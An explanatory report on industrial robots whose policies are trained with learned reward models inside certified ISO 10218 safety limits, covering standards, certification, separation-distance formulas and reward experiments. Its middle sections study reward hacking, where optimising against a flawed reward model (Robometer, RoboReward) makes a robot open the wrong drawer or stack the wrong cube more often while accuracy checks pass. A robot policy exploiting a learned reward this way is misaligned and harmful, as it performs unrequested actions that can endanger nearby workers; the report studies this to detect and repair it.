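# Robots with learned reward functions inside certified safety limits

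## Robot safety standards and learned objectives: the background

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves tools or parts about a workplace. Factories have traditionally put a fence around it. A collaborative application may have no fence, because the robot and operator share the same safeguarded space for at least part of the work (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, *New standards for industrial robots*, 2025). The operator is protected there by the safety envelope, a set of limits on position, speed, separation, force and stopping that the control system enforces whatever motion the robot's program commands. Engineers build the envelope from safety functions, which are control-system functions whose failure would raise the risk to people. Examples include speed monitoring and the protective stop that halts the arm when somebody comes too close.

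The rules for approving robots were developed for machines whose motions people had specified in advance. Some robots now run a policy, a trained program that turns sensor readings and an instruction into motion commands. Developers may train or select that policy with a learned reward, a scoring function fitted to data such as demonstrations or labelled videos. In that case nobody specifies the motion, and quite possibly nobody has specified the full task either. The limits on motion can still hold, but approval also depends on knowing what the robot will be doing, and it is much less clear whether that requirement can still be met.

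### Written tasks and trained ones

The older kind of robot runs a task program. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft glossary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines this as the set of instructions for motion and auxiliary functions that define the robot's specific intended task. A person called the task programmer prepares it.

Other definitions depend on this one. The operating space, for instance, is the volume the robot uses while performing all the motions that the task program commands. For a simple programmed arm, an engineer can work out that volume before production starts by running through the program and noting where the arm goes. A policy has no such list of motions, because the arm's path depends on what the camera sees. The cautious approach is to assume that the arm will use the whole restricted space, meaning everything inside the limits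 it cannot pass.

A trained policy is arguably a task program too, since the glossary allows for programming by means of algorithms with sensor data, and a file of network weights is a set of instructions of a sort. But classifying it that way doesn't help an assessor much. Although the weights determine how the arm responds to each camera image, nobody can tell from the weights which drawers the arm will open or what it will pick up.

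The change from one kind of robot to the other is gradual. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) arrange control methods on a ladder. Fixed trajectories and simple triggers are at the bottom, followed by programs that adjust a few parameters to sensor readings, solutions tailored to one problem on one hardware setup, and broadly pretrained models that engineers can adapt with little effort. A generalist controller that needs only an instruction or a demonstration is at the top. Each step up saves engineering work, including some of the work that used to produce a description of the task.

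Industry has not progressed very far. Kube and colleagues checked 324 models capable of manipulation against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of them. The individual scores deserve some caution because a language model helped make the judgements, although the researchers validated them against experts. The overall finding is probably right for early 2026.

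### The order of the standards

Machinery safety standards come in three types. Type-A standards are the most general. One of them, ISO 12100, describes how to assess the risks of any machine. The assessor defines the limits of the machine's use, identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk from each, and reduces any risk that is too high. Type-B standards deal with one aspect of safety across many machines. Two of them, ISO 13849-1 and the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 62061, cover the reliability of control systems that perform safety functions. ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function by performance level (PL), from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) for a similar purpose.

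ISO 10218 is a type-C standard, meaning it covers one kind of machine, the industrial robot. It prevails over more general standards where they conflict, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, a clause-by-clause comparison of the 2011 and 2025 editions. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the integrator, who builds the robot into an application and assesses its risks. The division makes sense because an arm with no gripper and no assigned task is, in Part 1's terms, only "partly completed machinery".

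Assessors need different kinds of knowledge to apply these standards. A performance level describes how dependably a safety function works, and an assessor can establish it from the monitor's circuits, components and software without knowing what the robot is for, although the level the function *needs* does depend on the application. An ISO 12100 risk assessment starts from the intended use, so an assessor can't begin one without knowing what that use is.

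### What the 2025 edition changed

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Much of the revision spells out what the 2011 text left implicit. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that Part 1 used to require a few safety functions and now requires more than 20. Both parts also gained cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder who can switch off a speed limit can hurt someone.

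The biggest addition concerns collaborative applications. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066:2016, had supplied the first detailed limits on force, pressure and speed for robots that work beside people. Most of its requirements are now in ISO 10218-2. Hartmann and colleagues report that the formula for separation distance is in a binding annex, while the contact limits for 29 regions of the body are in an informative (non-binding) one. However, the main text requires the integrator to measure forces and pressures. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to eventually become a standard of its own.

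The new edition does not use the term "collaborative robot". In the introduction to Part 1, ISO (2025) says that only an application can be collaborative, because collaboration depends on the application and not on the robot alone. An arm with rounded edges and good force sensing, for example, may be safe next to a person but become dangerous when fitted with a blade. SafeWork NSW, the workplace safety authority of New South Wales, similarly warns buyers in its *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* that purchasing a "cobot" does not make the machine safe for every tool, task or workplace.

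For learned policies, a change in definition matters more than any of this. The 2011 edition of Part 2 covered the robot system, roughly the robot, its gripper or tool, and their supporting equipment. The new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot application, defined as a machine comprising the robot system, the workpieces, the task program, and any machinery and equipment that supports the application and its intended tasks. By definition, the machine that the integrator assesses now includes the task program and the objects the robot picks up.

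Integrators must also consider more of the robot's life. Hartmann and colleagues count 22 kinds of task that the risk assessment must cover, up from 10. The additions include commissioning, application changes, software integration and disposal. The revision therefore requires both more monitoring that works regardless of the task and more knowledge of the task. A learned policy is compatible with such monitoring but hard to reconcile with the requirement for more task knowledge.

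An example in the introduction to Part 2 shows why the workpiece belongs in the definition. ISO notes that applications of the same kind can carry different levels of risk, and its examples include a small harmful payload, such as a hot metal bolt, and a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. In a programmed cell, the integrator decides which of the two the robot will handle. If the robot runs on a policy that selects objects by sight, the policy may make that choice, months after the integrator has finished the installation.

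### Two classes of robot, and what falls outside

Part 1 now sorts robots into Class I and Class II. A Class I robot must satisfy every one of these conditions:

- The moving parts of the manipulator weigh 10 kg or less.
- The maximum force it can exert is 50 N or less.
- The maximum speed at the tool is 250 mm/s or less.

Any other industrial robot is Class II. Ferraro and colleagues stress that the figures describe the hardware's full capability, so capping a large arm's speed in software does not make it Class I. The mass includes a moving base but not a fixed one, which puts most mobile robots in Class II.

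Class I robots get an easier ride on reliability. Their safety functions need only reach PL b or SIL 1, where a Class II robot needs PL d or SIL 2. The reason is that 50 N lies below the onset of pain in every body region that researchers at the University of Mainz tested. Even over the small contact area of 0.5 cm² in the test method, 50 N produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is also below the onset of pain. (Ferraro and colleagues spotted 1 cm² elsewhere in the same annex and would like a clarification.)

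Class I is about the strongest guarantee available for a robot with a learned objective. An arm too weak and too slow to hurt anyone by bumping into them stays that way under any reward, and its safety doesn't depend on monitoring software. But the guarantee doesn't cover what the arm is holding, which could be a scalpel. Ferraro and colleagues similarly note that a welding application calls for a higher performance level than an inspection task, and that an integrator who starts from a Class I robot may have to raise its performance level to meet the requirement.

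ISO 10218 does not cover many of the places where people imagine meeting a robot with a learned reward function. Both parts of the standard exclude household consumer products, service robots that the public can access, machines that lift people, and robots for medical, military, law-enforcement, underwater or space use. They do cover robots in warehouses and laboratories that are closed to the public. A home robot that loads the dishwasher is therefore excluded, even if its arm was made on the same production line as a factory robot's arm.

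Part 2 also excludes the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so it only partly covers a wheeled warehouse robot with an arm. It doesn't cover inherently dangerous loads either, such as acids or molten metal. That exclusion is easy to respect when a programmer chooses the load, but a robot that selects its own objects could leave the scope of the standard by picking up a bottle of acid.

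### What "certified" can mean

People in the industry use the word "certified" for several different things. ISO, which does not certify anything itself, defines certification strictly in *Conformity assessment* as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements.

The independent body has often examined only a component of the finished machine. *Certificate No. Z10 117181 0001 Rev. 03*, from the German testing company TÜV SÜD, covers two arms made by Franka Robotics. It records a voluntary test against ISO 13849-1:2023 at category 3, performance level d. In a category 3 control structure, no single fault disables the safety function. The certificate lists the product as a robot with its control and manipulator, and it lists no task. In an attestation for another arm, the Yu 5 from Agile Robots, TÜV SÜD notes that a partly completed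 machine is meant to be built into a finished one, which needs its own declaration of conformity.

The edition of the standard a robot is certified to also matters. In June 2025, Universal Robots' *TüV Rheinland certification* (2025) page, for arms common in collaborative applications, still listed ISO 10218-1:2011. European standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards, according to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2. Until then, two certified arms may have met rather different requirements.

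"Certified" can also refer to an individual safety function validated to a performance level. The annex to one certificate from TÜV NORD (2019) lists an emergency stop and limits on joint position, pose, force, power and stopping distance. These functions concern how the arm moves or stops and don't depend on why it is moving, which makes them useful around a policy that nobody fully understands.

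The complete application may have no certificate at all. Instead the manufacturer or integrator declares that it conforms. ISO/IEC (2004) call this first-party attestation, as distinct from attestation by a user or by an independent third party. A supplier may test and inspect its own product and declare the result, but only a third party certifies, as Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches* sets out. (European law decides when a third party has to be involved.)

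A declaration is only as good as the assessment behind it, which the integrator must carry out. Universal Robots' *Risk Assessment* guidance tells the integrator to consider all tasks throughout the lifetime of the application, and the company's *Integration and Responsibility* adds the duty to validate the application and choose the correct safety settings. Part 2 is also meant for companies that buy an arm and put the cell together themselves, as Nelson Shea points out, though these companies often assume otherwise.

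When a vendor says that a robot with a learned policy works within certified safety limits, this usually means that the policy itself is uncertified but runs underneath safety functions that somebody has validated, perhaps to PL d. That validation is useful, but it does not establish that the robot's task is safe.

### An example cell

An invented cell, with round numbers instead of any manufacturer's data, makes the difference concrete. A fixed arm opens drawers and brings parts to a worker at a bench. Its policy takes camera images and a spoken or typed request, and the developer has tuned it with a learned reward that scores video of the arm at work. The cell has these parameters:

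- moving mass of the arm: 20 kg
- payload: 2 kg
- reaction time, from the detection of a person to the start of braking: 0.15 s
- braking: a constant 2.5 m/s²

At 20 kg the arm is in Class II, so its safety functions need PL d. If it is moving at 1 m/s when the worker leans in, it travels 0.15 m before the brakes act and another 0.20 m while they slow it down, for a total of 0.35 m. The policy does not affect this distance, which is the same whether the arm was fetching the right part, fetching the wrong part, or doing something odd that scored well in training.

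Suppose the worker asks for a plastic housing and the arm delivers an open craft knife from the next drawer, blade first. This is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object that nobody named. The arm's speed and its separation from the worker were within their limits, and every safety function worked at its certified level. If a programmer had written the task, the program would not have included the knife drawer. When the robot uses a learned reward function, the integrator can still lock or empty that drawer, and probably should, but must first realise that the arm might open it.

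## How a learned reward shapes what a robot does

Developers build and deploy a policy like the one in the example cell in four stages: they collect data, fit a reward model to it, optimise a policy against the model's scores, and install the policy on a robot. The reward model is a neural network that computes the learned reward, often from camera images and a text instruction. Most problems start with this model. If it gives an unwanted behaviour a high score, training will tend to produce more of that behaviour, and quite possibly nobody will notice.

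### Where the scores come from

Learned rewards traditionally come from demonstrations. A person guides the robot through the task, and an algorithm infers a reward that scores that behaviour highly. Most such methods need new demonstrations for every new task, as Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues point out in *Robometer* (2026). A less laborious approach is to label each frame in a video of a successful attempt by how far through the video it comes, so the halfway frame gets 0.5. Wu, Yuan and colleagues labelled videos from 24 sources this way in *Large Reward Models* (2026), without anyone scoring a frame by hand. The weakness of this approach is that the labels rise with time even when the robot makes no progress.

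Other rewards are learned from preferences. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, and the developers fit a score r so that the chance of preferring clip A to clip B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Comparing two attempts is usually easier than scoring one. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a preference defines progress only relative to another attempt, so developers must convert it into a usable reward.

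A success classifier labels each attempt a success or failure based on how it ended. This label is easy to interpret but provides only one bit of information per attempt. In simulated tests, *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) found that policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned success signal.

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can supply a reward without robot-specific training. One method gives the model a video and a question about whether the robot completed the task, then uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. These scores are poorly calibrated, and developers often fine-tune the models on robot data.

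Developers want learned rewards because having people score thousands of attempts by hand is expensive and tedious. But *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and found that the easier a judgement is to obtain, the less can be inferred about the task from a high score.

### Robometer and RoboReward

The two most relevant reward models, both from 2026, are fine-tuned vision-language models. RoboReward takes a video and an instruction and returns a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most recorded robot data shows robots succeeding, so RoboReward's developers, Lee and colleagues, created examples of failure from successful videos by cutting them short and by changing the instruction. For instance, they might pair a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf.

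The larger version of RoboReward had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, missing the correct score by 0.665 points on average. When it supplied the rewards for training a real robot arm, the arm's success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied them. On a pick-and-place task, success rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with human rewards.

Robometer learned from over a million recorded attempts across 21 types of robot and human body. It estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame, and it also predicts which of two videos is better. Some of its training examples pair a video of a robot with an instruction for a different task, and the correct progress score for those is zero.

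On a real arm, Liang and colleagues used Robometer to raise a general-purpose policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less. With RoboReward, the policy reached 55%. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving top scores to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake. So researchers already knew about wrong-object failures in early 2026, and Robometer seemed to solve them.

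Robots learn little from scratch with either reward model. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks. Average success was 4.4% with Robometer's scores and 8.1% with RoboReward's, compared with 67% with the benchmarks' own rewards. These models are more useful for refining a policy that can already do some of the task, so the starting policy's habits, good and bad, largely determine which behaviors the reward can reinforce.

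### How optimisation changes the odds

In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts a task many times and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers often penalise large departures from the starting policy, partly because the reward model may be unreliable on unfamiliar behaviour. A standard version of the problem is to maximise

E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

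Here E[r] is the average reward, π₀ is the starting policy and π is the new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the old. The number β sets the price of moving, so a small β means strong optimisation. The problem has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

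Suppose a drawer-opening policy succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time, and fails in some other way 69% of the time. The scores below are illustrative, and β is 0.5.

| Outcome | Before | Score | exp(score/β) | Before × exp(score/β) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

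Success doubles, but wrong-object failures also rise by almost four-fifths, even though the reward model ranks success higher. Other failures become less common. Under gentle optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all attempts, which is 0.38 here. Opening the wrong drawer meets this condition because the policy's typical attempt fails without doing much and scores even lower.

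The result depends on how good the policy already is. If it started with 90% success and 5% of each kind of failure, the average score would be 0.77, and wrong-object failures would fall from 5% to 4.7%. The result also depends on how the outcomes are ranked. If the wrong drawer scored 0.85 instead of 0.75 in the original example, about 91% of attempts would end at the wrong drawer under strong optimisation (β = 0.02).

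### The CriticHack experiments

The starting rates in that example come from *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a diffusion policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A diffusion policy generates short sequences of movement by gradually removing noise. An attempt counted as a success if the robot opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot did not do that and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The researchers determined these outcomes from the simulator's record of drawer positions, which was not an input to the reward models.

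They also ran a control with the same starting policy, algorithm and budget, but used the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, and they tested each final policy on the same 512 episodes. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points, from the starting policy's rates of 17.2% success and 14.1% wrong-object failures.

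| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Success and wrong-object failures both increased in all five Robometer runs. Wrong-object failures did not increase in the control runs, which used the true reward. This suggests that getting better at pulling drawers doesn't by itself make a policy pull more of the wrong ones. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results.

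The published recipe in the table ends an attempt once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the probability passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

The second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions. Before training, Luo and colleagues made predictions for three arrangements. They predicted more wrong-object stacks when a near-red decoy was in the favoured position, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase in the other two arrangements, and the rate fell from 18% to zero. One of those two differed from the first only in that the cubes had swapped places. This pattern is good evidence for the explanation based on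 position, since a reward that encouraged carelessness would not produce it.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The researchers ran the drawer policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for the policy trained on each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training, but only to 10.0% after training on the true reward. The 95% interval for the gap between the two rewards is wide, roughly 4 to 25 percentage points, but excludes zero.

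These policies are too weak for an integrator to sensibly install. Even those trained on the true reward succeeded in only 20% of hardware trials. By the formula, the problem should shrink as success becomes the norm, provided that the reward ranks success above the wrong drawer. Robometer sometimes ranked them the other way. With a different starting policy and drawer layout, it gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.70 and successes 0.63.

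In a restricted version of the experiment, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns. In one run optimised against Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 in 64 attempts to 54, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

### Why the accuracy checks missed it

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that task success rises during training. Both checks passed in the main drawer experiment.

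The usual measure of how well a reward separates successes from failures is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was .850 overall but only .539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

Robometer's overall AUROC was .850, much higher than its .539 on wrong-object failures, because these made up only 72 of the 424 failures (17%). The other 83% were mostly easy to distinguish from successes, with an AUROC of .914. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two: 0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about .76.

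Luo and colleagues also rescored recorded attempts after changing only the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell to around 0.01, so Robometer was using the text. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 average for the original wrong-object failures, in which the robot had opened the top drawer. Robometer could detect that a drawer had been opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction.

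The likely cause is the training data. Two videos of different tasks from a collection of a million usually differ in scene and action as well as in the object, so a network can learn to tell them apart without learning to identify which of two drawers an instruction refers to. The researchers recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it, and concluded that offline accuracy is an effective signal of how training will turn out. That may well be true for success rates, but a success rate doesn't distinguish between safe and dangerous failures. An arm that stops short of the drawer it was told to open is much safer than one that opens a drawer of knives instead.

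### A check before training, and a repair

Developers can use the formula to check a proposed reward before any optimisation. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the reward. If wrong-object failures score above the average of the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures could replace any attempt, so their scores are compared with the average of all attempts. In stacking, they could replace correct stacks, so the comparison is with the average score of correct stacks.

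The check was correct in all nine main studies by Luo and colleagues, and in seven of them the prediction came before training. It needed 120 to 512 attempts, which a person could label from video if no simulator were available. Its main limitation is that someone must first think of the failure to look for. For example, a developer who labels wrong-drawer attempts will not learn whether the reward favours swinging the arm across the worker's side of the bench.

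When the check flags a reward, optimising more gently only slows the growth of wrong-object failures. The researchers fixed the problem by changing the images they gave Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position and rendered the images again. An attempt that wrongly opened the upper drawer then appeared to have achieved nothing, and the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

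The result, in the last row of the drawer table, is about as good as training on the true reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong-object stacks. On the real arm, wrong-object failures came to 10.8%.

Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help. A cruder rule that cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm did not help either. On the drawer task, 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm, and training under the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

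The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, and it assumes the instruction names everything the robot should move. That assumption could cause problems for a request like "get the mug from behind the bottle", where doing the job properly includes moving the bottle.

### Frozen policies, run-time scoring and continued learning

A learned reward's effect after installation depends on whether the robot still uses it. In the simplest case, the developer trains the policy, freezes its weights and ships it without the reward model, so testers can examine the same program that the robot will run. The robot's movements may still vary, since a diffusion policy starts from random noise, but its tendencies won't change unless its surroundings do. Freezing also preserves any faults the policy learned in training. All the policies in the Franka trials were frozen, and the ones trained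 on Robometer still opened the wrong drawer.

In other systems, the robot uses a learned score to select actions as it works. *DiVeR* (2026) describes the usual arrangement: the policy proposes several short action sequences, a network called a verifier scores them, and the robot executes the one with the highest score. *RL²-VLA* (2026) explicitly treats the verifier as a reward model. The policy can remain frozen, as in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where the verifier learns from the outcomes of the policy's earlier attempts. In *DenseReward* (2026), Fang, Dong and colleagues used one reward model both to help train a policy and, in a separate simulated test, to choose among 28 candidate movements at each step.

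Wan and colleagues treat ranking as one of the milder uses of a score, because the policy generates the candidates without access to the score and errors average out. That seems too generous when there are many candidates, since picking the highest score favors candidates that were mistakenly scored too high. The policy discussed earlier succeeds 17% of the time and opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time. For simplicity, we can treat each candidate as a complete attempt and have the robot pick the highest-scoring of eight. If opening the wrong drawer always scores slightly below success, the robot picks it about 17% of the time. If it always scores slightly above success, the robot picks it whenever it appears among the eight, which happens 70% of the time (1 − 0.86⁸).

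An assessor should treat a run-time verifier as part of the policy, because replacing the verifier can change what the robot does even if the policy's weights stay the same.

Training may continue after deployment. Wan and colleagues describe Sirius, a system in which an operator takes over at difficult moments and the recorded corrections are used in the next policy update. Another method, RECAP, learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human interventions. It more than doubled throughput on the hardest household tasks and roughly halved the failure rate, which is a good reason to continue training after deployment.

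If a robot keeps learning in use, earlier test results describe a policy it no longer runs. At one delivery a minute over two eight-hour shifts a day, an arm would complete 5,040 attempts, the length of one CriticHack training run, in a little over five days. In principle, a similar shift towards wrong objects could happen between one weekly inspection and the next. A developer can reduce this risk by retraining elsewhere and releasing frozen versions, each tested separately.

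Some systems are hard to classify. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) begins with run-time scoring and turns it into a way of adapting the policy. It is therefore worth asking a supplier which files can change after installation, and what can change them. (The answer also affects legal approval, since European law attaches extra duties to "self-evolving" behaviour.)

### Why a safety penalty is not a limit

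Putting safety into the reward can make a policy safer, but it doesn't impose a limit, because the optimiser can trade safety penalties against task performance. The RoboStep reward of Zhang and colleagues, for example, adds safety-related terms to the terms for task progress. In the training data for DenseReward, scores fall after a collision.

Suppose a robot arm has two ways of delivering a part that start out equally likely. The careful way scores 0.5. The hurried way scores 0.8 but passes too close to the worker, so the developer subtracts a penalty of 0.2. The hurried way still scores higher, at 0.6, so optimisation makes it more common. With β = 0.5, a penalty of 1 would cut its share from 50% to about 20%, and a penalty of 3 would cut it to about 0.45%, or four or five close passes in every thousand deliveries. In the formula, a finite penalty multiplies a behaviour's probability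 by a positive number, so the probability never reaches zero.

Developers can instead limit the policy's average safety cost. This stops the policy from exceeding that average in exchange for better task performance, but it doesn't limit the severity of any single event. If the cost is peak contact force and the limit is an average of 1 N per cycle, a policy can meet it with 499 cycles of no contact and one impact of 500 N. If costs can't be negative, the limit does restrict how often large ones occur. In this example, impacts of 500 N or more can happen in at most one cycle in 500.

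Both approaches also need to detect the event. In the drawer experiments, Robometer received eight frames from each 300-step attempt, and a brief knock could easily fall between two of them. A hard run-time constraint instead blocks or replaces a command before it reaches the motors, whatever reward the policy learned from.

Penalties are still useful because they can reduce how often the safety envelope has to act. If a penalty cuts protective stops from 40 a shift to 4, the cell gets more work done, and there are fewer times when a failed safety function would leave someone exposed. Staff also have less reason to ask for looser limits.

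A robot can be trained with its safety limits already in place. Wan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Thumm and Althoff trained a simulated arm beside recorded human motion. A safety layer allowed an action only if the arm could still stop before the person could come within its range. The layer also improved the learned policy, because dangerous collisions no longer cut training episodes short.

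The integrator should still set stopping distances and force limits as if the penalty did not exist. The policy may behave differently around people who move in ways its training data didn't include, and the next round of training could unintentionally weaken the penalty's effect.

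## Speed and distance limits that keep robots away from people

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) brings a robot to rest before a person can reach it. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the control system slows or stops the arm if that distance is shorter than the distance needed to stop in time. Like the stopping distance in the example cell, the distance needed doesn't depend on the policy's objective.

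### Adding up the distances

The required distance, called the protective separation distance, has to cover everything that can close the gap before the robot is at rest:

1. The person keeps approaching, at an assumed speed that is commonly 1.6 m/s, while the system reacts and the robot brakes.
2. The robot keeps moving until the brakes act.
3. The robot travels further while braking.
4. Part of the person's body may get past the sensor before it responds, and the measured positions of the person and the robot may be slightly wrong.

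The person's movement often accounts for the largest part of the required separation distance. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), for example, the robot took 0.1 s to react and another 0.43 s to stop, long enough for a person to walk 0.85 m.

The last item depends heavily on the sensor. For sensing fine enough to detect a hand, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) allows 0.08 m for intrusion and 0.02 m each for errors in the person's and the robot's positions.

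Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, write the sum in a form equivalent to this:

d = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C

- d is the distance between the person and the robot.
- v_h is the person's assumed approach speed.
- v is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T is the reaction time, from detection to the start of braking.
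- a is the robot's braking deceleration, assumed constant.
- C is the allowance for intrusion and measurement error.

The braking time is v/a, so the first term is the distance the person walks. The next two terms are the distances the robot travels before and during braking.

A control system usually knows d and needs to find v. Multiplying by 2a and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

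v² + 2(aT + v_h)v + 2a(v_hT + C − d) = 0

Its positive solution is the highest permitted speed:

v = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as its conventional baseline, with v_h = 1.6 m/s, T = 0.15 s, a = 2.5 m/s² and C = 0.25 m. The example cell has the same reaction time and braking, so with the same C it is permitted the speeds below.

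| Distance to person | Permitted speed | Person travels | Robot travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.01 m/s | 0.25 m | under 0.01 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.15 m |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s | 0.89 m | 0.36 m |
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s | 1.14 m | 0.61 m |

The figure for 2 m is easy to check. At 1.41 m/s the arm needs 0.56 s to brake, or 0.71 s including the reaction time. The person covers 1.14 m in that time. The arm covers 0.21 m before braking and 0.40 m while braking, and the allowance of 0.25 m brings the total to 2.00 m.

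The arm may not move towards the worker when they are less than 0.49 m apart, so it can't hand over a part under speed and separation monitoring (SSM) alone. It can put the part on the bench and wait for the worker to take it, or the integrator can permit contact and limit the force.

If the arm were holding the craft knife from the earlier example, SSM would stop the arm before the worker reached it, but the worker could still walk into the stationary blade.

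### Detecting a person in time

A light curtain is a row of beams that triggers a stop when something breaks one. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across an area, often a horizontal plane near the floor. In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, each scanner had an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot ran at full speed when both were clear, slowed steadily as a person crossed the warning field, and stopped when the person entered the protective field.

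Newer sensors can follow a person instead of just reporting that someone has crossed a line. Parma and colleagues note that certified systems for tracking people in real time have started to reach the market, and that radar has improved considerably. They used a combined radar and camera sensor to double-check the operator's position. Another option is ultrasound: Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* (2026) covers the July launch of a certified 3D sensor that its maker claims is the first of its kind. (Whichever sensor an integrator chooses, its reliability grade has to suit the safety function.)

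ISO 13855, a type-B standard, covers how far a safeguard should be from a hazard. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the basic formula in the latest edition:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance, and K is the approach speed, either 1.6 m/s for walking or 2 m/s for a reaching arm. T has a different meaning here and is the total time from detection until the machine is safe, including braking. D_DS is how far a body part can reach past the safeguard before triggering it, and Z is extra distance for factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes.

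Suppose the example cell has a light curtain and the arm's top speed is 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.55 s to stop, and a hand moving at 2 m/s would cover 1.10 m in that time. Because this exceeds 0.5 m, the integrator may use walking speed (1.6 m/s) instead, which reduces the distance to 0.88 m. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm across, the intrusion formula in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. The curtain must be about 1.01 m from the nearest point the arm can reach, before any allowance for Z. The arm's travel doesn't need to be added, because the distance is measured from the edge of its reach.

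The third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (November 2024), covers moving hazards more fully. It adds a calculation for mobile machines when a person's direction of approach is unknown. According to Pilz, integrators must now also account for any movement of the hazard towards the person after the safeguard triggers. The formula for this includes the speed a machine might gain while its control system is responding.

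### Assumptions that a policy can break

The calculation needs an accurate measure of how quickly the robot stops, which depends on the arm's speed, pose and load. With a programmed arm, the integrator can find the worst point on the path and measure there. Pilz's guide says to use the longest of ten measurements. A learned policy may extend the arm further or pick up a heavier load than in any test.

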